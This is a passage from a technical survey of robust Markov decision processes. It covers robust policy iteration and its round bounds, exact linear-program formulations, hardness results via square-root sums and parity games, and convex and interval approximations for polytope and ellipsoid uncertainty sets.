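Robust policy iteration avoids the union by examining only a few of its members. Iyengar introduced it for robust problems in 2005. It starts with any deterministic policy and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the exact worst-case value $v^{\pi}$ of the current policy.
2. In every state, find the action with the largest $r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}p^{\top}v^{\pi}$. If no action improves on $v^{\pi}(s)$ in any state, stop. Otherwise switch to the best actions.

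In the machine example, the machine keeps working with a probability between 0.97 and 0.99. Suppose the owner starts with the policy of running it until it breaks. This policy has a worst-case value of 25.2, so the algorithm switches to selling at once, which has a value of 40. Running the machine for one more period before selling it would give $1+0.99\cdot0.97\cdot40=39.4$, so the algorithm stops after two evaluations with the exact answer.

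Each round makes at least as much progress as a robust backup. If $\pi'$ is the new policy, then $T^{\pi'}v^{\pi}=Tv^{\pi}\ge v^{\pi}$. Repeated application of $T^{\pi'}$ raises the values further until they reach $v^{\pi'}$, so

$$v^{\pi}\;\le\;Tv^{\pi}\;\le\;v^{\pi'}\;\le\;v^{*}.$$

The error is therefore multiplied by at most $\gamma$ each round, and the algorithm never returns to a policy it has improved on. Since there are finitely many policies, it must stop. This argument alone does not rule out an exponential number of rounds.

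The cost of a round depends on the evaluation. Suilen and Pérez timed policy iteration with their linear program on a problem about bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states of an ordinary Markov decision process behave. They proved that such a metric is the optimal value of a robust process whose states are pairs of the original states. With $\gamma=0.9$ and Gurobi as the solver, the times were:

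| States of the robust process | Value iteration, precision $10^{-6}$ | Policy iteration | Policy iteration with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 333 s, 143 rounds | 15.2 s, 6.7 rounds | 12.1 s, 5.8 rounds |
| 10,000 | 5,298 s, 143 rounds | 392 s, 7.8 rounds | 314 s, 6.9 rounds |
| 160,000 | over 2 hours | out of memory | out of memory |

The policy iteration figures are averages over ten random starting policies. Pruning discards an action once the latest changes in value rule it out as optimal, and in these runs it always saved one round. Policy iteration was 13 to 22 times faster than value iteration until the single large program no longer fitted in memory. Value iteration here solved a separate linear program for each inner problem, so a specialised inner method would narrow the gap.

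### Counting the rounds by eliminating actions

In 2011, Ye developed an argument that bounds the number of rounds policy iteration can need on ordinary Markov decision processes. Asadi and colleagues extend it to every compact (s,a)-rectangular set. They write the problem in costs, but the argument is the same for rewards.

Define the gap of an action as the amount lost by taking it once and then continuing with the optimal values:

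$$g(s,a)=v^{*}(s)-\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}p^{\top}v^{*}\Big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

Optimal actions have a gap of zero. The gaps in a policy limit its error from both sides:

$$\max_s g(s,\pi(s))\;\le\;\|v^{*}-v^{\pi}\|_\infty\;\le\;\frac{\max_s g(s,\pi(s))}{1-\gamma}.$$

The lower bound holds because a policy that uses action $a$ in state $s$ loses at least $g(s,a)$ there, even if all its later actions are optimal. The upper bound holds because the loss in a state is at most the gap of the action taken there plus $\gamma$ times the largest loss in any state.

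Suppose now that the current policy isn't optimal, and that its largest gap is $g$, for action $a$ in state $s$. Its error is at most $g/(1-\gamma)$, so after $L$ more rounds the error is at most $\gamma^Lg/(1-\gamma)$. Once $\gamma^L<1-\gamma$, the error is below $g$. But any policy that uses $a$ in $s$ has an error of at least $g$, so policy iteration will never use that action there again. Every $L$ rounds eliminate at least one action from one state, and at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ of them have a positive gap. The total is therefore at most about

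$$|S|\,(|A|-1)\,L,\qquad L=\Big\lfloor\frac{\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln\gamma}\Big\rfloor+1 .$$

$L$ is 2 at $\gamma=0.5$, 22 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma=0.99$. The bound does not depend on the rewards, probabilities or radii, and its proof does not use the shape of the uncertainty set. For sets with curved boundaries, the bound counts exact operations on numbers that may be irrational. The older bound that Suilen and Pérez had carried over from ordinary processes is larger by more than a factor of $|S|$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 states, it is about 11,500 rounds per action instead of 22.

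For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration with the evaluation program is thus a polynomial-time algorithm for all rational (s,a)-rectangular polytopes. It isn't strongly polynomial, because the known polynomial-time methods for general linear programs take longer when the numbers have more digits. Asadi and colleagues show that the greedy step can be carried out with one policy evaluation, on a larger process with one state for every state-action pair and absorbing states that hold the current values. A strongly polynomial method for evaluating a policy would therefore make the whole algorithm strongly polynomial.

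### Evaluating a policy without a linear program

Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its actions are distributions and it minimises the value. Nature can therefore also use policy iteration. It picks one distribution per state, solves the linear system for the resulting values, replaces each distribution with the worst one for those values, and repeats until nothing changes. In the example with the uncertain probability of staying, suppose nature starts with $\lambda=0$ and obtains a value of 0.7. Leaving has a higher value of 1, so nature switches to $\lambda=1$. The value falls to 0.4 and no further switch lowers it, so the evaluation is exact after solving two linear systems.

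Action elimination gives no useful bound here because nature has too many actions. Interval sets can have exponentially many vertices, and so can $L_1$ balls once some probabilities can reach zero. For example, suppose an $L_1$ ball covers 20 successors with nominal probabilities of 0.05 each, and nature can move a total probability of 0.475. At each vertex, one successor gains probability, nine drop to zero and one drops to half its nominal value, which gives more than 18 million vertices.

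Asadi and colleagues therefore count cumulative probabilities instead of vertices. As in the proof for the sorting methods, let $F_k$ be the total probability of the $k$ worst successors, here ranked by $v^{\pi}$, under nature's current distribution. For $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls, the true worst case attains the maximum $F_k^{*}$ for every $k$. The expected value that nature still fails to take away in a state is

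$$\sum_{k}\big(F_k^{*}-F_k\big)\big(v^{\pi}_{k+1}-v^{\pi}_{k}\big),$$

where every term is non-negative. Nature's remaining error is at least $\gamma$ times the largest such term in any state, and at most $\gamma n/(1-\gamma)$ times that term, with $n=|S|$.

The rest of the argument resembles the elimination of actions, except that a shortfall in probability shrinks instead of an action disappearing. For the state and the $k$ with the largest term, the value difference is fixed, so if the shortfall $F_k^{*}-F_k$ stayed above half its present size, the error could never fall below $(1-\gamma)/(2n)$ of its present size. Policy iteration shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, so the shortfall must halve within about $\ln\!\big(2n/(1-\gamma)\big)/\ln(1/\gamma)$ rounds, or 73 rounds for 100 states at $\gamma=0.9$.

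These shortfalls can't keep halving indefinitely. The sorting methods build every distribution by adding and subtracting the nominal probabilities, the radius and 1, so each shortfall is a sum of about $n$ given numbers with small whole-number coefficients. Asadi and coauthors had shown in earlier work on $L_\infty$ sets that such sums occupy only about $n\log n$ different binary scales, where numbers share a scale if they lie between the same two neighbouring powers of two. This follows from a counting argument. If there were many more scales, one could pick a long list of sums, each larger than all the smaller ones combined, so different subsets of the list would have different totals. But the list would have more subsets than there are possible totals, which is a contradiction.

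Each halving moves a shortfall to a lower scale. There are at most $n^2$ pairs of a state and a value of $k$, so for a fixed discount factor the evaluation takes on the order of $n^3\log^2n$ rounds. This was the first such bound for $L_1$ sets, and it improved on the earlier bound for $L_\infty$ sets by a factor of $n$.

### Sharper bounds and further polytopes

Five months later, in October 2026, Zhong and Ye reduced the count from cubic to linear in the number of states. They use the fact that for intervals and $L_1$ balls, nature's choice depends only on the order of the values. If the current values rank the states in the same order as $v^{\pi}$, the next distributions are already the true worst case. Otherwise, let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in $v^{\pi}$ between two states that are in the wrong order or tied under the current values. The error after the next round is at most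 $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and $\Delta$ never exceeds the current error. So $\Delta$ at least halves every $T_\gamma$ rounds, where $T_\gamma$ is the smallest whole number with $\gamma^{T_\gamma}<(1-\gamma)/2$.

Each positive $\Delta$ is a difference between two entries of the fixed vector $v^{\pi}$. The $n$ entries have about $n^2/2$ pairwise differences, but these fall on at most $2n-3$ binary scales. This is because each difference is a sum of gaps between neighbours in the sorted list, and the largest of those gaps nearly determines the scale of the difference. For 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, $T_\gamma=29$, so one evaluation needs at most $197\cdot29+2=5{,}715$ rounds.

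For weighted $L_1$ and Wasserstein balls, where the order of the values alone doesn't fix nature's choice, Zhong and Ye show that the quantity that replaces $\Delta$ still comes from a finite list, which $v^{\pi}$ and the weights or transport costs determine. The list has on the order of $n^4$ entries. This is enough for the first strongly polynomial bounds for these sets. For a fixed discount factor and known rewards, the orders of magnitude are:

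| Polytope | Rounds to evaluate one policy | Operations per change of the agent's policy |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ balls, intervals, weighted $L_\infty$ balls | $n$ | $n^4+n^2\lvert A\rvert$ |
| Weighted $L_1$ balls, Wasserstein balls | $n^4$ | $n^7+n^2\lvert A\rvert\log n$ |

The agent changes its policy at most on the order of $n|A|$ times. In the last column, the first terms count the operations for solving nature's linear systems, at $n^3$ each, and the second terms count those for the greedy step. The bound of Asadi and colleagues for $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls is $n^6\log^2n+n^2|A|$.

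These figures are guarantees, and results in practice are very different. Asadi and colleagues ran policy iteration in exact rational arithmetic on problems with up to 256 states, using $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ sets. Four of their five benchmarks were standard: grid navigation, inventory management, machine replacement and random processes. At $\gamma=0.5$ and a radius of 0.05, iteration counts on these four stayed in the low double digits even at 256 states, and trends were similar at other discount factors. The plots show iteration counts but not how long the exact arithmetic takes, which matters because the fractions grow with the number of states.

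The fifth benchmark is a long chain that Asadi and colleagues built to make policy iteration slow. On this chain, the number of rounds the agent takes grows in proportion to the number of states. The elimination bound grows at the same rate if the number of actions per state stays fixed, so its dependence on the number of states can't be improved in general, although its constant may be far too large.

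### A single linear program after all

The nonconvex union rules out a linear program in the value vector alone, but extra variables can change that. Grand-Clément and Petrik had found convex formulations of a smoothed version of the problem, which left open whether a tractable exact one exists. Zhong and Ye construct an exact linear program by writing out the whole run of policy iteration. Since they know in advance how many rounds are enough, they give each round its own block of variables. The block for round $k$ works as follows:

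1. It evaluates the policy $\pi^k$. Its variables are the values $v^k_s$, a worst-case value $t^k_{sa}$ for every action, and the dual multipliers. The constraint $v^k_s\le t^k_{sa}+2V\big(1-\pi^k_s(a)\big)$, where $V$ is a bound on all values, applies fully if the policy uses action $a$ and has no effect otherwise. Maximising first the sum of $v^k$ and then the sum of $t^k$ makes both exact.
2. It finds the best actions. A variable $w^k_s$ falls to the largest $t^k_{sa}$, and a marker $z^k_{sa}\ge1-(w^k_s-t^k_{sa})/\varepsilon$ falls as low as it can. The input determines a number $\varepsilon$ below every positive difference that can occur, so the marker is 1 for the best actions and 0 for all others.
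3. It chooses the next policy among the marked actions and breaks ties by their position in the input.

Each round has several goals that the program must meet in order of priority. Zhong and Ye combine them into one objective, weighting them by descending powers of a huge integer $W$ so that no later goal can outweigh an earlier one. In the last block, the policy may mix the marked actions freely. The optimal solutions then contain the exact robust value and every optimal memoryless policy, including randomised ones.

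For a fixed discount factor, the size of the program is polynomial, but it can be very large even for small problems. Ten states with two actions each, interval sets and $\gamma=0.9$ give 20 state-action pairs and 581 blocks. The formulas of Zhong and Ye give upper bounds of 1.2 million variables and 4 million inequalities for this problem, while the program that evaluates one of its policies has 220 variables. The objective contains powers of $W$ up to about the 2,900th, so even if $W$ had only seven digits, some coefficients would have more than 17,000 digits. No floating-point solver could use such a program. It is of theoretical interest because any strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs of this family would also solve robust problems with arbitrary (s,a)-rectangular polytopes.

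### What remains hard

The strongly polynomial bounds cover particular families of polytopes, and there is a reason why they don't cover all of them. Zhong and Ye show that a single state with a single action is enough to encode any linear program with a bounded, non-empty feasible set $X$. The action always returns to the same state, the discount factor is $\tfrac12$, and nature chooses the reward, which their framework allows. Let the possible rewards be the numbers $\tfrac12c^{\top}x$ for $x\in X$. A constant reward $\rho$ is worth $\rho/(1-\tfrac12)=2\rho$, so the robust value is

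$$\min_{x\in X}c^{\top}x .$$

A further argument extends this to linear programs without a known bounded feasible set, so a strongly polynomial algorithm for all polytopes would give one for all linear programs. Whether such an algorithm exists is the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century, and it was still open when Zhong and Ye wrote. The difficulty comes entirely from the inner minimisation, so the sequence of decisions does not add to it.

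The other limit concerns the discount factor and arises even with the simplest polytopes. In a discounted-sum game, two players move a token along a graph, one trying to maximise the discounted sum of rewards and the other to minimise it. To express the game as a robust Markov decision process, Suilen and Pérez let nature choose any distribution over the permitted successors of each action. The resulting uncertainty sets are interval sets with bounds of 0 and 1, and their vertices correspond exactly to the opponent's moves.

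Jurdziński showed in 1998 that parity games reduce to discounted-sum games. In a parity game, each position carries a number, and the winner of an infinite play depends on whether the most important number that recurs forever is even or odd. The best algorithms known as of 2026 are quasipolynomial, which is slightly slower than polynomial. An algorithm for robust Markov decision processes that runs in polynomial time for every discount factor would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which would settle a long-standing open question. Zhong and Ye add that a polynomial-size exact linear program would do the same if an algorithm could construct it and read off the answer in polynomial time for every discount factor.

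This doesn't contradict the bounds for fixed discount factors, because the reduction needs values of $\gamma$ extremely close to 1. The value $\gamma=0.999999$ has only six decimals, but it makes $T_\gamma$ about 14.5 million, and each additional 9 multiplies $T_\gamma$ by a little more than ten. Ordinary policy iteration can also need exponentially many rounds when $\gamma$ is part of the input. An ordinary Markov decision process can still be solved in polynomial time by linear programming at any rational discount factor, but no comparable linear program is known for the robust problem.

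## Exact solution when the set is not a polytope

A polytope with rational data gives rational optimal values, so an algorithm can write them down exactly. A Euclidean ball can produce an irrational value in a single backup. Let three absorbing states pay 1, 0.5 and 0 in every period, so that with $\gamma=0.9$ they are worth 10, 5 and 0. A fourth state pays nothing and has one action, which leads to these three states with nominal distribution $\hat p=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$. Nature may choose any distribution within a Euclidean distance of $1/10$. No probability can reach zero at this radius, so the closed form is exact:

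$$\min_{p}\,p^{\top}v=6.5-\frac{\sqrt{50}}{10}=6.5-\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\approx5.793 .$$

The value of the fourth state is 0.9 times this, about 5.214. This value is irrational even though all the data are rational. The worst distribution is also irrational, since $\sqrt2/20$ of probability moves from the first successor to the third. Sets that couple the actions of a state can produce irrational values even when they are polytopes, but here an irrational value arises with a single action.

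A number with a single square root is easy to compare with a rational number. The minimum is greater than 5.79 if $\sqrt2/2<0.71$, which squaring both sides confirms, since $0.5<0.5041$. The comparison becomes difficult when several roots appear in one sum.

### Comparing sums of square roots

If a state moves to $n$ such states with equal probability, its value contains a sum of $n$ square roots. To check this value against a threshold, we must compare the sum with a rational number, and to choose between two actions, we may have to compare two sums. These can be close. For example, $\sqrt{10}+\sqrt{11}\approx6.4789$ and $\sqrt5+\sqrt{18}\approx6.4787$.

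The standard form of this question is the square-root-sum problem. Given positive integers $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and $K$, is $S=\sum_i\sqrt{a_i}$ at least $K$? The problem dates from 1976, and Elder's *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (November 2026) still lists a polynomial-time algorithm for it as a longstanding open problem. Equality is easy to check, because $S=K$ only if every $a_i$ is a perfect square. If some $a_i$ is not, computing the roots to enough digits gives the answer, but it is unclear how many digits are enough. For example, $\sqrt{999{,}999}+\sqrt{1{,}000{,}001}$ is less than 2,000 by only $2.5\times10^{-10}$.

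A classical argument does give a bound. Suppose the $a_i$ are distinct, greater than 1 and not divisible by any square above 1. Multiply $S-K$ by all the numbers obtained from it by changing the signs of some of the roots. The product is a non-zero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. Each of the other $2^k-1$ factors is at most $S+K$ in absolute value, and therefore

$$|S-K|\;\ge\;(S+K)^{-(2^k-1)} .$$

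For the 20 smallest such integers, from 2 to 33, the sum is about 78, and the bound allows a gap so small that it first appears after 2.3 million digits. Real gaps are probably much larger. Elder points out that an explicit bound requiring only polynomially many digits would give a polynomial-time algorithm. Stronger bounds exist when the numbers under the roots are fixed, but *Convexity is overrated* (2026) explains that they give no uniform algorithm when those numbers are part of the input. The paper also shows that the same comparison makes finding exact shortest paths on four-dimensional polytopes hard.

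### The reduction in three layers

In May 2026, Asadi and colleagues showed that robust processes can encode every instance of the square-root-sum problem. Converted from costs to rewards, their construction for Euclidean balls has these layers:

1. **Absorbing states.** Write each $2a_i$ as a sum of $M$ squares, $u_{i1}^2+\dots+u_{iM}^2$. For every $u_{ij}$, create one absorbing state worth $u_{ij}$ and one worth $-u_{ij}$, by paying $(1-\gamma)u_{ij}$ or its negative in every period.
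2. **One state per root.** State $i$ pays nothing and moves to its $2M$ absorbing states. Each has nominal probability $1/(2M)$, and the radius of the ball is also $1/(2M)$.
3. **An initial state.** It pays nothing and moves to the $n$ root states with equal chances and no uncertainty.

Every state has a single action, so only nature has choices to make. To ask whether $\sqrt2+\sqrt{13}\ge5$, write $2\cdot2=2^2+0^2$ and $2\cdot13=5^2+1^2$. This gives $M=2$, so the nominal probabilities and the radius are all $1/4$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the two root states have the following values:

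| Root | Values of the successors | Their Euclidean norm | Worst expectation | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt2$ | 2, 0, −2, 0 | $\sqrt8=2\sqrt2$ | $-\sqrt2/2\approx-0.707$ | −0.636 |
| $\sqrt{13}$ | 5, 1, −5, −1 | $\sqrt{52}=2\sqrt{13}$ | $-\sqrt{13}/2\approx-1.803$ | −1.622 |

The initial state's value is 0.9 times their average, which is $-0.2025\,(\sqrt2+\sqrt{13})\approx-1.0165$. Nature can therefore keep the agent's value at or below $-0.2025\cdot5=-1.0125$ exactly when $\sqrt2+\sqrt{13}\ge5$, which is true because the sum is about 5.02.

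Pairing the values $u$ and $-u$ makes the nominal expectation zero, so no centring is needed and only the norm remains. Because the radius equals each nominal probability, no probability can become negative. The squares keep the data rational, since an absorbing state with value $\sqrt{13}$ would need an irrational reward. Asadi and colleagues find them greedily by repeatedly subtracting the largest possible square. Each step roughly halves the number of digits, so even very large integers need few squares. Padding the shorter lists with zeros gives all root states the same $M$.

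Since the nominal distributions are uniform, each ball in the middle layer is also a likelihood ellipsoid, here with $t=1/4$, so the hardness applies to likelihood ellipsoids too. It holds for any fixed discount factor $\gamma\in(0,1)$, whereas the parity-game obstacle for polytopes arises only when $\gamma$ is part of the input.

### The dual norm and other exponents

The norm in the third column is a special case of the penalty that Kumar and colleagues derived for every $L_p$ ball. When $v$ needs no centring, the penalty is the radius times $\|v\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$ and $1/p+1/q=1$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the $L_1$ norm is the largest absolute entry, and the dual of the $L_\infty$ norm is the sum of the absolute entries. Neither of these two duals involves a root, which also explains why rational data give rational results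 for the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls, both of which are polytopes.

For any other integer $p$, the dual exponent is $q=p/(p-1)$, and the absorbing states have values $\pm u^{p-1}$. Raising their magnitudes to the power $q$ gives $u^p$, so the sum inside the norm is an integer and the norm is a fractional power of that integer. A middle state then produces $a_i^{(p-1)/p}$, but the usual $p$-th-root problem involves $a_i^{1/p}$.

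Asadi and colleagues prove that the two problems are equally hard. For $p=3$, take the question whether $\sqrt[3]2+\sqrt[3]3\ge3$ and multiply both sides by $2\cdot3=6$. The first term becomes $3\cdot2^{4/3}=3\cdot4^{2/3}$ and the second becomes $2\cdot3^{4/3}=2\cdot9^{2/3}$, so the question is now whether

$$4^{2/3}+4^{2/3}+4^{2/3}+9^{2/3}+9^{2/3}\;\ge\;18 .$$

The answer to both versions is no, because the left side is about 16.2. When a multiplier is too large to write out as repeated terms, the greedy method splits it into a few squares, which move inside the powers.

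For every fixed integer $p>1$, deciding whether the value of a robust process with $L_p$-ball uncertainty sets reaches a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of $p$-th roots with an integer, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the first problem would also solve the second in polynomial time. This result is weaker than a proof of NP-hardness.

### Exact decisions and approximate values

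The hardness applies only to exact yes-or-no answers. Value iteration still contracts by $\gamma$ and reaches any given tolerance in the usual number of backups. In the instance above, the value and the threshold differ by 0.004, so any approximation with a smaller error gives the correct answer.

Much closer comparisons are also easy once the gap is known. For the roots of 999,999 and 1,000,001, the greedy method needs five squares. With $\gamma=0.9$, the threshold is $-162$, and the value differs from it by about $2\times10^{-11}$. The error of value iteration from zero falls below this gap after about 290 backups. But nobody can rule out a family of instances whose gaps shrink so fast that the required number of digits grows exponentially.

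This hardly matters if the goal is only a good policy. If the values of two actions differ by $10^{-11}$, choosing the worse one at every step lowers the total value by at most $10^{-11}/(1-\gamma)$.

### An upper bound from polynomial equations

The existential theory of the reals consists of statements that some real numbers satisfy a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. Asadi and colleagues express the threshold question for $L_p$ balls in this form. The unknowns include the values and nature's distributions, and the equations must ensure that each distribution is a worst case.

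For a Euclidean ball of positive radius $\rho$, this takes multipliers $\mu_i\ge0$ for $p_i\ge0$, a multiplier $\xi\ge0$ for the ball and a multiplier $\nu$ for the sum of the probabilities. A permitted distribution $p$ is a worst case exactly when some multipliers satisfy

$$v_i-\nu-\mu_i+2\xi(p_i-\hat p_i)=0,\qquad \mu_ip_i=0,\qquad \xi\,\big(\|p-\hat p\|_2^2-\rho^2\big)=0 .$$

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. In the running example with radius $1/10$, they hold with $\mu=0$, $\nu=5$ and $\xi=25\sqrt2$. The number $25\sqrt2$ does not have to appear in the formula, which only requires that a suitable $\xi$ exist. The same method works for a general integer $p$, because the derivative of a $p$-th power is also a polynomial.

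Adding the equation $v(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,p_s^{\top}v$ for every state leaves only one possible value vector, because the robust backup has a unique fixed point. One more inequality compares an entry of this vector with the threshold. Asadi and colleagues state the bound for processes in which the agent has no choices. Binary variables that select the agent's actions can extend the formula to the full problem.

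Asadi and colleagues cite polynomial space as the best upper bound for the existential theory of the reals. Meiburg (2026) has since lowered this bound, in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, to the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside polynomial space. Algorithms in these classes can test whether most branches of a computation accept, and can nest such tests to a fixed depth. For square-root sums alone, Meiburg shows that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm needs only one level of these tests. A gap remains between the root-sum lower bound and the upper bound for $L_p$ balls.

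### Why policy evaluation becomes the obstacle

The bound on the number of rounds of robust policy iteration doesn't depend on the shape of the set, so it also holds for sets that are not polytopes. But each round requires computing the exact value of a policy, which may be irrational, and then comparing actions exactly. Asadi and colleagues note that a polynomial number of such operations does not imply polynomial running time on a real computer.

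Nature's own policy iteration shows the difficulty in one state. Let a state pay nothing and have three successors, itself, a state worth 10 and a state worth 0, with $\hat p=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, radius $1/10$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Under the nominal distribution the state is worth 4.9091. Switching to the worst distribution for these values and solving again gives 3.7503, and a second switch gives 3.739822. The true value is

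$$\frac{2.916-\sqrt{0.481356}}{0.5942}\approx3.739821 .$$

Two switches therefore give five correct decimals, but the process never stops, because the curved boundary always contains a slightly worse distribution. In this example, solving a quadratic equation gives the exact value. With many uncertain states, each state's equation can contain the irrational values of other states, which leads to nested roots.

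Evaluating a policy is nonetheless a convex problem. For Euclidean balls, duality turns it into a second-order cone program in the same way as it gives a linear program for polytopes:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{v,\;\mu\ge0,\;\nu}\;\;&\sum_s v(s)\\ \text{subject to}\;\;&v(s)\le r(s)+(\gamma v-\mu_s)^{\top}\hat p_s-\rho_s\,\|\gamma v-\mu_s-\nu_s\mathbf 1\|_2\quad\text{for all }s .\end{aligned}$$

An interior-point method solves this program to any tolerance. An approximate evaluation is enough to obtain a good policy, which follows from the same bound that justifies the stopping rule of value iteration.

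The contrast with polytopes widened in November 2026, when OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The algorithm answers the question that Zhong and Ye had to leave open a month earlier. For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration is now strongly polynomial for every rational (s,a)-rectangular polytope, because each policy evaluation is one linear program.

The same algorithm handles a single second-order cone constraint, but it handles several only if their quadratic parts are multiples of one another. Elder explains that this doesn't settle the square-root-sum problem, because the direct encoding of $k$ roots uses constraints $x_i^2\le a_i$ in $k$ different variables and so meets the condition only for $k=1$. The evaluation program above also has one cone constraint per uncertain state, so the algorithm can solve a single inner problem over an ellipsoid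 but generally can't evaluate a whole policy.

### A convex program for a smoothed problem

For the optimal policy, even the approximate problem has no obvious convex form, because the maximum over actions makes the region $v\le Tv$ non-convex. *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2022) gives a convex formulation that works for both polytopes and ellipsoids.

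They first smooth the maximum over actions. Let $q_a=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_p p^{\top}v$ be the worst-case value of action $a$. The agent may randomise but pays a penalty for moving away from equal probabilities, measured by relative entropy and divided by a parameter $b>0$. The best it can then do is

$$\frac1b\log\Big(\frac1{|A|}\sum_a e^{\,b q_a}\Big).$$

This approximation is below the true maximum by at most $\log|A|/b$. For two actions with values 6.5 and 6 and $b=10$, it is about 6.43, compared with a true maximum of 6.5. Over the whole horizon, the error is at most $\log|A|/(b(1-\gamma))$, so a larger $b$ gives a better approximation.

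The second step replaces each value by $x_s=e^{\,b v(s)}$. The smoothed constraints become

$$x_s\;\le\;\sum_a\omega_{sa}\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\prod_i x_i^{\gamma p_i},\qquad \omega_{sa}=\frac{e^{\,b\,r(s,a)}}{|A|} .$$

For a fixed $p$, the product is a concave function of $x$, because its exponents are non-negative and sum to $\gamma<1$. Taking a minimum preserves concavity, and so does the positively weighted sum that the exponential puts in place of the maximum. The constraints therefore define a convex region. With non-negative rewards, maximising $\sum_s x_s$ over this region, subject to $x_s\ge1$, gives the exact smoothed values $v(s)=\log(x_s)/b$.

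The constraints still contain nature's minimum, which duality removes. For the polytope $\{p\in\Delta:Bp\le c\}$, one action's minimum is the largest value of

$$\tau+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha\log\frac1\alpha+\frac{1+\log\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha-c^{\top}\xi$$

over $\alpha\ge0$, $\xi\ge0$ and $\tau$, where $\tau\le\alpha\log(x_i/\alpha)+(B^{\top}\xi)_i$ for every successor $i$. The new ingredient is the exponential cone, the set that describes inequalities of the form $z\le\alpha\log(x/\alpha)$. Solvers exist for this cone, though Grand-Clément and Petrik know of no precise complexity bound for them.

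A Euclidean ball needs the same exponential cones, plus one quadratic cone for each state and action to express a bound of the form $\|y\|_2^2\le2\xi q$. With 100 states and 10 actions, both shapes use 101,000 exponential cones, and the ball adds 1,000 quadratic ones. Each action needs its own $\tau$. The conic programs as printed omit $\tau$ and apply one bound per successor to the sum over all actions, which in effect makes nature use the same distribution for every action of a state.

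The main obstacle to using these programs is the size of the numbers. An error of at most $\epsilon$ requires $b=\log|A|/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$, and the coefficients are then

$$\omega_{sa}=|A|^{\,r(s,a)/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))-1} .$$

With 10 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is $10^{999}$, and a variable $x_s$ can be as large as $10^{10{,}000}$. The largest double-precision number is about $10^{308}$. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, with two states, three actions and $\gamma=0.8$, the numbers reach $10^{66}$ at $b=10$, where the guaranteed error is still 0.55. At $\gamma=0.9$, value iteration guarantees an error of 0.01 after 66 backups, using numbers no larger than 10.

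Zhong and Ye's single linear program has since removed the smoothing for polytopes. It can't simply carry over to balls because, as with coupled actions, no rational formula turns a rational solution into $6.5-\sqrt2/2$. Replacing its linear constraints with cone constraints would not be enough either, because the construction needs a number smaller than every positive difference between two actions. The size of the denominators gives such a number for polytopes, but for balls these differences include differences between sums of square roots, for which no polynomially long lower bound is known.

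## Accuracy and running time of polytopes, ellipsoids and interval approximations

A designer who only needs a good policy can accept approximate values, and cares more about how strong a guarantee each shape gives from the same data and how long the computation takes. In May 2026, Schnitzer and colleagues compared polytopes and ellipsoids on both measures, using models in which many transition probabilities depend on the same few unknown parameters. They built their methods into PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic systems.

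### Learning parameters instead of probabilities

One model describes a Mars rover that communicates with its controller over two unreliable satellite channels. A message gets through with probability $w_1u_1+w_2u_2$. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are known and depend on the rover's position, while the channel reliabilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unknown but the same everywhere. Every message therefore provides information about all positions, most of which is lost when each transition gets a separate interval.

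Here, an expression is a distinct formula for a transition probability, written $f(u)=c_f+b_f^{\top}u$. Transitions with the same expression have the same probability, so Schnitzer and colleagues pool the observations of those transitions, an established technique called parameter tying. $N_f$ is the number of pooled trials, and $K_f$ is the number in which the transition occurred.

To build the polytope, they compute the usual binomial confidence intervals $[\ell_f,h_f]$, but for each expression instead of each transition, so fewer intervals share the permitted error probability $\delta$. The region contains every parameter vector that satisfies all the intervals at once:

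$$U=\{u\in D:\;\ell_f\le c_f+b_f^{\top}u\le h_f\;\text{ for every expression } f\}.$$

Here $D$ is a box of permitted parameter values. $U$ is empty when no parameter vector fits all the intervals. If the formulas are right, $U$ contains the true parameters with probability at least $1-\delta$, so it is empty with probability at most $\delta$. An empty $U$ is therefore evidence that the formulas are wrong. In that case, the original intervals can still be used.

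The regression ellipsoid described earlier uses the same pooled counts:

$$M=\lambda I+\sum_f N_f\,b_fb_f^{\top},\qquad \hat u=M^{-1}\sum_f b_f\,(K_f-N_fc_f),$$

$$E=\{u:\;(u-\hat u)^{\top}M(u-\hat u)\le\beta^2\},\qquad \beta=\frac12\sqrt{\ln\frac{\det M}{\lambda^{m}}+2\ln\frac1\delta}+\sqrt{\lambda m}.$$

The matrix $M$ and the factor $\beta$, which comes from the concentration bound, determine the ellipsoid's shape and size, respectively. The number of parameters is $m$, and the constant $\lambda=0.01$ keeps $M$ invertible. The factor $\tfrac12$ bounds the noise in a yes-or-no observation.

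### Three outer approximations

Both regions couple the transitions of all states, which makes the exact robust problem NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use three outer approximations, whose worst cases are safe bounds:

- **Per state and action.** Nature may pick a different parameter vector from the region for every state-action pair. Each inner problem is a linear program over $U$ or a second-order cone program over $E$.
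- **Per expression.** Two linear programs, or two cone programs, find the lowest and highest value of each expression over the region. The results form an interval set, so value iteration can use the fast method for intervals from then on.
- **Per parameter.** Two programs for each parameter give the smallest box around the region. The limits of each expression over that box follow from the signs of its coefficients.

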